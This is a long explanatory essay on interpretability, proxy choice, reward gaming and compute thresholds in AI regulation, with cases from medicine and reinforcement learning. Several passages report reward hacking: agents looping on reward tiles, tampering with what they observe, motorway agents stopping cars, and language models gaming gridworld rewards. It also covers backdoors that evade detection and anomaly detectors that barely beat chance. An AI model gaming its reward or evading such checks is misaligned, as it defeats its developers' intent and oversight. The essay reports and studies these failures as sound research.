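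This happens in an invented example with 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people. Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both groups, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 4% to 2% for the young. But 800 of the old people are vaccinated and only 100 of the young. Of the 900 vaccinated people, 82 catch flu, or 9.1%. Of the 1,100 unvaccinated people, 76 do, or 6.9%. A logistic regression without age gives vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, but one that includes age gives it a negative weight.

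A reader can correctly take either version as a description of what the model does, but would be wrong to take the positive weight as a fact about vaccines. Rudin similarly distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and she defines interpretability by what is useful in a particular field. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. She recommends models with few, meaningful inputs, and he warns that a linear model need not have either property.

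They disagree more about what to give up for transparency. Lipton thinks that insisting on readable models could prevent the use of better ones, for instance in medicine. He also thinks that explanations after the fact can be useful even if they don't show how the model works, but warns that developers could optimise them to be plausible but misleading.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) supports the common view with a formal comparison. It ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about why they classified a particular case as they did. Under standard assumptions, linear and tree-based models rank better than neural networks, but neither of the two clearly ranks better than the other. The ranking measures work for a computer, so a linear model with 100,000 weights could do well on it and still be too long for any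 doctor to check.

### The pneumonia model

A project in the mid-1990s tested how well machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression because of an alarming result from another readable model.

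That model consisted of rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. In a 2017 talk, Caruana gave a second reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

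The usual tests could not have found this fault. Patients with asthma would also do well in held-out records from the same hospitals, so the dangerous rule would make predictions on those records more accurate and better calibrated. An anomaly detector would not have flagged these patients, because asthma is common. People noticed the fault because the rule was short enough to read and contradicted what they knew about medicine.

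The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the developers could correct it by changing the weight for asthma to zero or a positive number. They assumed the neural networks had learned it too, and they knew ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might have learned to send them home. The rules revealed a problem in the data that mattered for every model trained on it.

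Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input affects the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a map for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The model had 56 terms, and its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but the results on this data set support Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.

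The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate was strange because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had recorded every normal heart rate as zero, as in the lender's failed database. Here the convention was harmless as long as everyone kept to it, but a hospital that entered real heart rates would give the model values it had never trained on.

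Readers can still miss such problems. The asthma rule was easy to notice because it contradicted basic medical knowledge, but a weight half its proper size would look plausible. Deleting a bad input may not be enough either. If developers remove asthma and refit the model, a related input, such as wheezing, may take over part of its effect.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, a logistic regression. Despite its simple form, the model could be a black box in Rudin's sense because it was proprietary.

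*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, about one for every eight stays it flagged. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

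*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that the alert threshold was within Epic's recommended range and that the AUC was much worse than Epic had claimed. The disagreement was partly about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified the onset of sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Someone reading the model's weights would not have learned that its target was based on billing codes.

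The same coefficients also gave different results in different hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 (which could be useful). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

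Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a boosted ensemble of trees, so it is harder to read than the first. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version had fixed coefficients, while the second trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, and the first between 0.65 and 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

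Epic changed several things at once, so this is not a clean test of readable against opaque models. Wong and colleagues suspect that the first version did badly in part because it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so an alert after that comes too late to help much. Anyone with a list of the inputs could have raised this objection, and Epic could have built a new logistic regression that left antibiotics out.

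The better model still needed monitoring. Between 2.2% and 7.1% of patients had sepsis, depending on the health system, and the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100. If the health system with a threshold of 14 had used 37 instead, it would probably have missed many more cases. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

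The second version also comes with a rule much like an ODD monitor. Epic recommends ignoring its scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The rule is sensible, but at the University of Michigan it excluded 30% of sepsis cases, leaving many patients without a usable prediction.

Monitoring is harder once staff act on a model's output. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt both, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in how often the hospitals recorded sepsis, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

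### Backdoors and unplanned abilities

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding false records to the training data or by altering a model's parameters. In a shallow decision tree, the backdoor would have to be a branch, such as one that approves everybody whose debts are between 33.3% and 33.4% of income. Anyone who printed the tree would see it, but the same branch could easily go unnoticed among a million tests in a forest.

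A secret exception is even harder to hide in the lender's formula, because a given change in one input always moves $z$ by the same amount, whatever the others are. False records could still distort a weight for everyone. Hiding an exception is easier in a spam filter with one weight per word, where an attacker could give a nonsense word such a strong weight that any message containing it gets through. Sorting the weights by size would reveal the word, unless the attacker had spread the effect over hundreds of words. Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under assumptions from cryptography, that backdoors can escape detection even in some simple trained models.

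Developers who scan the lender's formula or the forest for unknown abilities will find almost nothing, because both can only return a chance of default. Developers of a small language model that runs on a laptop still need to do this scan, and they also have to consider whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

A small, readable and narrow model takes little work to inspect. The lender can skip the scan for abilities, set sensible limits for the three inputs, and check for a weight with the wrong sign in an afternoon. But to learn whether the model's estimates are still calibrated, the lender has to wait for loans to be repaid or to fail, just as it would with a neural network.

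## Alignment when the model has no goals

Even a perfectly calibrated model can do harm if its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. Whether this is an alignment problem depends on what "misaligned" means, and people use the word for at least three situations:

- **Poor proxy.** The designer chose a bad proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about.
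- **Gamed proxy.** A search process found a way to score well on a proxy without doing what the designer wanted.
- **Acquired goal.** The system pursues a goal of its own, which differs from the one its developers trained it for.

The lender's formula has no goals, so only the first two could apply to it. This is why views on simple models differ most on alignment.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

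Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to predict who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

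The software uses a patient's insurance records from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicts how much the patient's care will cost in the coming year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, a year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The mismatch arose because hospitals and clinics spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons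 include poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of care in one group and $700 in another, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. People in the first group are admitted at 7 units of illness, but people in the second need 10. At 8 units, the predicted costs are $8,000 and $5,600, so only the patient from the first group is admitted. Both predictions are correct, so a more accurate model of cost would not remove this disparity.

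Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict, by training three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of these patients who were Black | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
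| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

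The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because it depends partly on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. The experiments also show only which patients each model would select, not whether those patients would become healthier.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

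A poor proxy like this one can arise with only a fitted function, or even without machine learning. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills could make much the same mistake.

### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor proxy for illness before anyone tried to exploit it. Other proxies work well at first but become less reliable once people treat them as targets, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a story about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. They also mention students who raise their average grade by taking easier courses.

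Economists study a similar difficulty, called the principal–agent problem. For example, an employer may have to set incentives for a worker whose actions are hard to observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes designing rewards for AI systems as a closely related problem. In both cases, rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what matters.

People can game a proxy even if the model that computes it has no goals. If clinics learned that expensive patients get places in the care programme, they could order extra tests for the patients they wanted to enrol. Spending would then be a worse guide to illness than when the developers fitted the model. Spammers exploit a linear filter in the same way when they add innocent words to their messages.

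### Searches that do not understand the task

An automatic search can also game a proxy without understanding it. In digital evolution, a computer keeps a population of programs or designs, copies those that score best on a fitness function, randomly changes the copies and repeats the process. The fitness function is the researcher's measure of what the result should achieve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of robot controllers selected by how far the robot walks before it falls. If the researcher measures this by where the robot's head ends up, a tall robot could score well by toppling forward, and its controller would be copied more than one that made the robot take two steps.

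Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. One of their four categories is misspecified fitness functions, where researchers asked for something different from what they thought they were asking for. A collection of the most striking cases can't show how often this happens, but it shows that what the search produces needs no goals. Copying and selection do the searching, and the finished controller may be just a fixed sequence of movements.

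Training the lender's formula is also a search for parameters that give a low loss. With four parameters and many borrowers, this search can do little to fit quirks in the records. But a small formula can come from a very large search, as Google Flu Trends did.

An agent that exploits its reward can also be tiny. Leike and colleagues built two test environments for this problem, which they call reward gaming. In one, an agent steers a boat around a small track and gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but the boat can also earn 3 points every two moves by stepping off an arrow tile and back on. If every second tile on the track has an arrow, a proper lap earns points at the same rate, so the reward does not favor laps.

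A table with one number for each combination of position and move would be enough to learn this loop. For eight tiles and four moves, the table would have 32 numbers, which a person could easily read.

In the other environment, the agent waters tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on what the agent observes, and when the agent stands on one tile, every tomato appears watered. The agent gets the maximum reward by staying there while the tomatoes dry out. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes interfering with a reward function from interfering with its inputs, and the tomato agent interferes with the inputs.

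### How capability changes the behaviour

Small agents can exploit some proxies, but capability may still matter. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents of varying capability on nine flawed proxies, using simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood sugar control, and the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they defined a "true reward" that measured what the designers were supposed to want.

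The proxies had three kinds of fault. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too little. Others measured a concept wrongly, such as by using average speed in place of journey time. One measured speed only near a junction, which was too small an area.

Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times, depending on the simulation. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars joining a motorway, and its proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars before the junction so the other drivers never had to slow down.

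The proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car stops instead of joining the motorway. In an example with ten cars on the motorway and one waiting to join, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second if it joins. If it stops, the other ten travel at 24 and the average rises to $240/11$, or about 21.8. But if the stopped car needs ten minutes to cover the next kilometre, the average journey time for that kilometre rises from 50 seconds to about 92.

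In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where agents gamed the proxy. Cost and illness were also closely correlated in the health records. Developers can therefore be only partly reassured when a proxy tracks their goal in ordinary data.

Other kinds of capability mattered as well as size. Pan and colleagues varied training time in Riverraid, the precision of the agent's actions in traffic and the amount of infection testing in the epidemic. More training, finer control and better information each tended to lower the true reward.

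The other four proxies caused no such fall as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which increased both rewards. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

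Two of the five falls depend on whose interests define the true reward. In the blood sugar simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but could be politically unpopular. The motorway result is more convincing because nobody wants to be stuck at a junction so that others can drive faster.

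The sudden changes are also harder to attribute to scoring than jumps in language models' test results, because the agents' behavior changed. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing an agent's actions with those of a small agent that a person had checked. In the motorway task with average speed as the proxy, this trusted agent had a single layer of four units. Each detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

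The motorway agents support the view that larger models create new problems, but the boat race shows that a small agent can have a similar one. The difference probably depends on how hard the loophole is to find. In the boat race, moving back and forth between two tiles is easier to learn than completing a lap, so low capability doesn't prevent the problem.

### Language models in the boat race

Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from large commercial models, in which researchers noticed the behaviour only afterwards. It includes 2025 reports by METR, which evaluates AI models, and by OpenAI on its chat models' tendency to flatter users. Outsiders usually can't retrain these models to find the cause, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them without further training.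 The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not describe the goal.

In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 13.3 but scored 3.4 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In another environment, all four models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there.

The boat race is less clear. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off one arrow tile, even after its reasoning described this back-and-forth movement. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of the visible reward, 24.1 compared with GPT-5-mini's 9.4. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a poor strategy even for earning the visible reward, and it looks more like getting stuck than successful cheating.

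Some of the failures also came from not knowing the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, closing more than half of the gap to the Thinking model, which scored 48.4 without being told. They emphasise the remaining gap, but missing instructions explain much of the original failure.

A good score can mislead too. One environment tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden measure because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model accepted human control.

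Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. That reward increased, but performance on the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes got worse. They think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. The problem appeared across the range of sizes, so unlike Pan and colleagues, they did not find a size at which it began. Changing the prompts and how the training encouraged exploration did not solve it.

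### When the reward is right

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even if its designers chose the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often still avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

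Even a model with two weights can make the maze agent's mistake of going to red things instead of doors. Suppose a robot gives every object it sees a score,

$$s = w_1 \times \text{red} + w_2 \times \text{door}$$

and moves towards the object with the highest score. Each input is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, all pairs of weights that add up to 1 score the training objects identically. The robot might end up with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. In a new building with blue doors and a red chair, the doors score 0 and the chair scores 1, so the robot goes to the chair.

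The lender's formula can have the same ambiguity if two inputs always occur together among past borrowers. But the formula would only produce a wrong estimate, while the robot would move competently towards the wrong object. So only a system that acts can acquire a goal, though it can be a small one. Because the robot's model has only two weights, the developers could also notice the problem before the robot moved.

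Whether this robot has a goal depends on the definition. It has one if a goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about in different settings. Under Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition of an optimiser, the robot is a borderline case, because it compares options by an explicit score but doesn't plan. A two-weight formula is not capable of deceptive alignment, which requires much more.

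### Whether a bad label is misalignment

Some researchers use "misaligned" very broadly. *AI Alignment* applies it even to an agent that fails to clean a room as its owner wants, though it counts this among the less risky cases. One can object that the word loses its meaning if it also covers the health-cost model, because it would then apply to a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high. The model accurately predicted what its developers had asked for, and Obermeyer and colleagues already have a more precise name for the problem, label choice bias. Calling the software misaligned might lead a hospital's managers to imagine a system that resists correction, when they only needed to change the label.

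The word "alignment" can be defended here because it points to the right remedy, a better specification of the target. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that developers don't need a new statistical technique to correct bias caused by a poorly chosen label, but do need to understand the field well enough to choose a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose that recommendation systems should aim at wellbeing instead of clicks. Someone who has learned to question a chatbot's training target may also think to question the target of a hospital's risk score.

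This reply is convincing for poor proxies but only partly convincing for gamed ones. A strong search may find an error in the improved proxy too, so developers also need to test for loopholes or limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites several proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises. The reply fails for an acquired goal. The CoinRun agents already had the right target in training, so a more careful definition of a coin would not have helped. They needed training levels with the coin in different places.

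| Meaning | What it requires | Simple example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | A fitted function, or just a ranking | Patients ranked by expected cost | A better label |
| Gamed proxy | A search, by people, by training or by the system itself | A boat agent with a table of 32 numbers | A better proxy, tests for loopholes, a weaker search |
| Acquired goal | A system that acts | A robot with two weights | More varied training, tests in new settings |

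"Misalignment" is therefore a reasonable term for the health-cost model's problem if the speaker says which meaning applies. Otherwise, the listener can't tell whether to change the target label, look for loopholes or vary the training.

### Which meaning each division uses

The category these failures fall into depends on how safety research is divided. The classifications below use each division's definitions, setting aside for now that the last three divisions cover only general-purpose systems or AGI.

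| Division | Poor proxy | Gamed proxy | Acquired goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Distributional shift |
| DeepMind, 2018, and CSET, 2021 | Specification | Specification | Specification |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment or robustness |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2021 | No clear place | Performance and robustness | Performance and robustness |
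| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Development, at the validation step | Development | Development, or control if the fault appears in use |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Mistake | Misalignment if the system knows, otherwise a mistake | Misalignment if the system knows, otherwise a mistake |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |

Acquired goals cause the most disagreement. The 2018 DeepMind scheme compares what people want with how the system behaves, so a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has a specification problem. But in the 2017 gridworlds, a specification problem exists only if the visible reward differs from the hidden measure. In CoinRun they are the same, so the failure is one of robustness. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the failure fits under both alignment, where they warn that a system may not pursue the objective its designers wrote down,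 and robustness, where they discuss agents that misgeneralise and carry out the wrong routine.

The 2025 Google DeepMind definition is the narrowest because it covers only systems that know they are acting against their developer's intentions. Under this definition, any harm the health-cost model caused would count as a mistake, even if the same label had caused the same harm for years.

Mohseni and colleagues' approach has the opposite limitation. Their generalisation error compares a model's verdict with the true outcome $y$, but somebody has to choose what $y$ is. If $y$ is whether a patient's care will cost at least $7,000, the model in the invented example has zero error, although it turns away people at severity 9 in the second group.

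## Model size as a dividing line in research and law

Parameter count is an unreliable sign of which safety problems a model has. A boat-racing agent can game its reward with a table of 32 numbers, while some of the simulated motorway agents did so only once their networks were large. Lawmakers have still sorted models by size, usually measured by training compute, because they need a quick way to decide which ones deserve attention.

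### From a logistic regression to the EU threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer carries out to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression with 50 features to 100,000 records and passes over them 100 times. For each record, the computer needs about 100 operations to multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results, and about 100 more to work out how each weight should change. The total is

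$$200 \times 100{,}000 \times 100 = 2\times 10^{9}$$

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a processor used for training AI models, performs about $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, the bank's regression would take about six millionths of a second. Reaching the EU threshold would take a thousand A100s a year.

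*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. The table applies this estimate to a model that could run on a laptop. For the forest, the table counts one operation for each value that the fitting program examines at each level of each tree.

| Model | Approximate training compute |
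|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50 features | $2\times10^{9}$ |
| Forest of a thousand trees, ten levels deep, same records | $5\times10^{10}$ |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion fragments of text | $7.2\times10^{23}$ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | $10^{25}$ |

By far the largest gap in size is between the two narrow models and the language model. The EU threshold is higher still, so it separates some language models from others. Although a person can read the regression and no one can read the forest, the threshold does not distinguish between them.

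### Compute, use and revenue in current law

The AI Act uses different markers for different systems. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The US law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the Act also allows regulators to use indicators and benchmarks. Regulators may need these because a developer could train a model above the threshold and then distil it into a nearly as capable model below it.

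How the Act treats most other systems depends on their intended use. It lists certain uses as high-risk, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. A system for this purpose is on the list even if it has only four parameters.

American rules have relied more on compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, uses the same compute threshold and places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The California law does not cover a bank's credit model, even if the bank earns far more than that, because the revenue test applies only to developers who meet the compute threshold.

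### Whether a logistic regression is an AI system

The EU's high-risk rules apply to the lender only if its software counts as an AI system. The Act's definition requires, among other things, that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

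The guidelines also exclude simple prediction systems, which perform no better than a basic statistical rule. One example is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

People have read the passage on regression in two ways. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the passage excludes regression only when its purpose is mathematical optimisation. The Commission's own examples include a learned model that speeds up a weather simulation. The lender's formula doesn't do this kind of optimisation, so on this reading it is an AI system. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article by lawyers in Data Protection Report about the draft, says that regression methods "could" fall outside the definition and finds no obvious logic behind the examples.

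Other parts of the guidelines support the ICCL's reading. The European Commission describes basic data processing as following fixed instructions without learning at any stage, but a logistic regression learns its weights from data. The guidelines also list spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples as AI systems, and developers can build both with logistic regression. The lender's formula distinguishes between applicants, whereas a rule that predicts the average would give everyone the same estimate.

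The question is still open, because the guidelines are not binding and rule out any automatic list of systems that are covered or excluded. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle it. The Commission also promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

If the broader exclusion prevailed, the lender could avoid the high-risk rules by using a regression instead of a random forest. This might encourage lenders to choose readable models, which Rudin would welcome. But either model can wrongly reject self-employed applicants if a web form enters zero years of work for them, and those applicants would have the Act's protection only if the lender used the forest.

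### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute is a poor measure of risk even among language models. Sara Hooker led Cohere's research laboratory at the time. Cohere develops language models and therefore has an interest in how governments regulate them. It made similar recommendations in a guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

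Her main evidence is that small models have improved quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and distillation. Leaderboard scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data, so the real improvement may be smaller, but leaks are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

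Hooker also objects that a count of operations leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. A developer can add a search tool, or let the model work longer on each answer, without adding training compute. Several models may also work in sequence, so the risk comes from the whole system. Hooker accepts that some harms increase with size, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data, but these already appear in models far below the legal thresholds. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ over another number.

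She proposes an index that combines several measures of risk, with extra scrutiny for the top 5% to 10% of models each year. The threshold would keep up with progress, but the number of models regulators examined would not depend on how many were dangerous, so they might examine harmless models in some years and miss dangerous ones in others.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which general-purpose models regulators should examine. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. They think Hooker's essay overlooks this role and misdescribes the existing rules.

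Their case for the filter is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is cheap to measure, and the company that rents out the processors can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Reducing compute to avoid the rules also tends to make a model less capable. And because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares small developers.

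Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat larger ones. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold. This is a good reason to watch the largest models, but a weaker reason to ignore a smaller one that catches up a year later.

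A first filter can also miss a dangerous model, in which case nobody may test it at all. Selecting a harmless model only wastes some of the developer's money on tests. Improvements after the main training run make misses more likely. Heim and Koessler report that these can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually adds only about 1% to the compute count. For the language model in the table, a twentyfold gain would be equivalent to $1.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, above the EU threshold. However, developers can improve larger models in the same way, so the largest may still be the most capable.

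Later work suggests the filter is harder to maintain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that people could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using more computation when they run it. This has a limit, because a model as capable as GPT-4 may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computation. But a threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model, which a developer cannot fully know before release.

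The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold covers more models every year. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used for training grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed $10^{26}$. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

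Hooker and her critics disagree less about simple models than it seems. Heim and Koessler write that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute, and they expect other rules to deal with some of the risks from models that used little compute. The compute filter was not meant to show that the models it leaves out, such as a credit model, are safe.

### Why laboratories use capability levels

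AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly sort models by what they can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could create new ones. OpenAI commits to particular safeguards for models that reach each level.

A laboratory can use capability levels more easily than a regulator can because it has the model and can test it during development. The regulator needs to decide which models to examine, but the laboratory must decide how well to guard a model it already has. It cannot determine whether the model could help someone make a weapon just from knowing that training took $10^{26}$ operations, but it might find out by testing the model.

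Capability levels depend on good tests, so they are less reliable when a model has abilities nobody planned or can detect that it is being tested. The lender's formula would never reach these levels, but it can still wrongly refuse people loans.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

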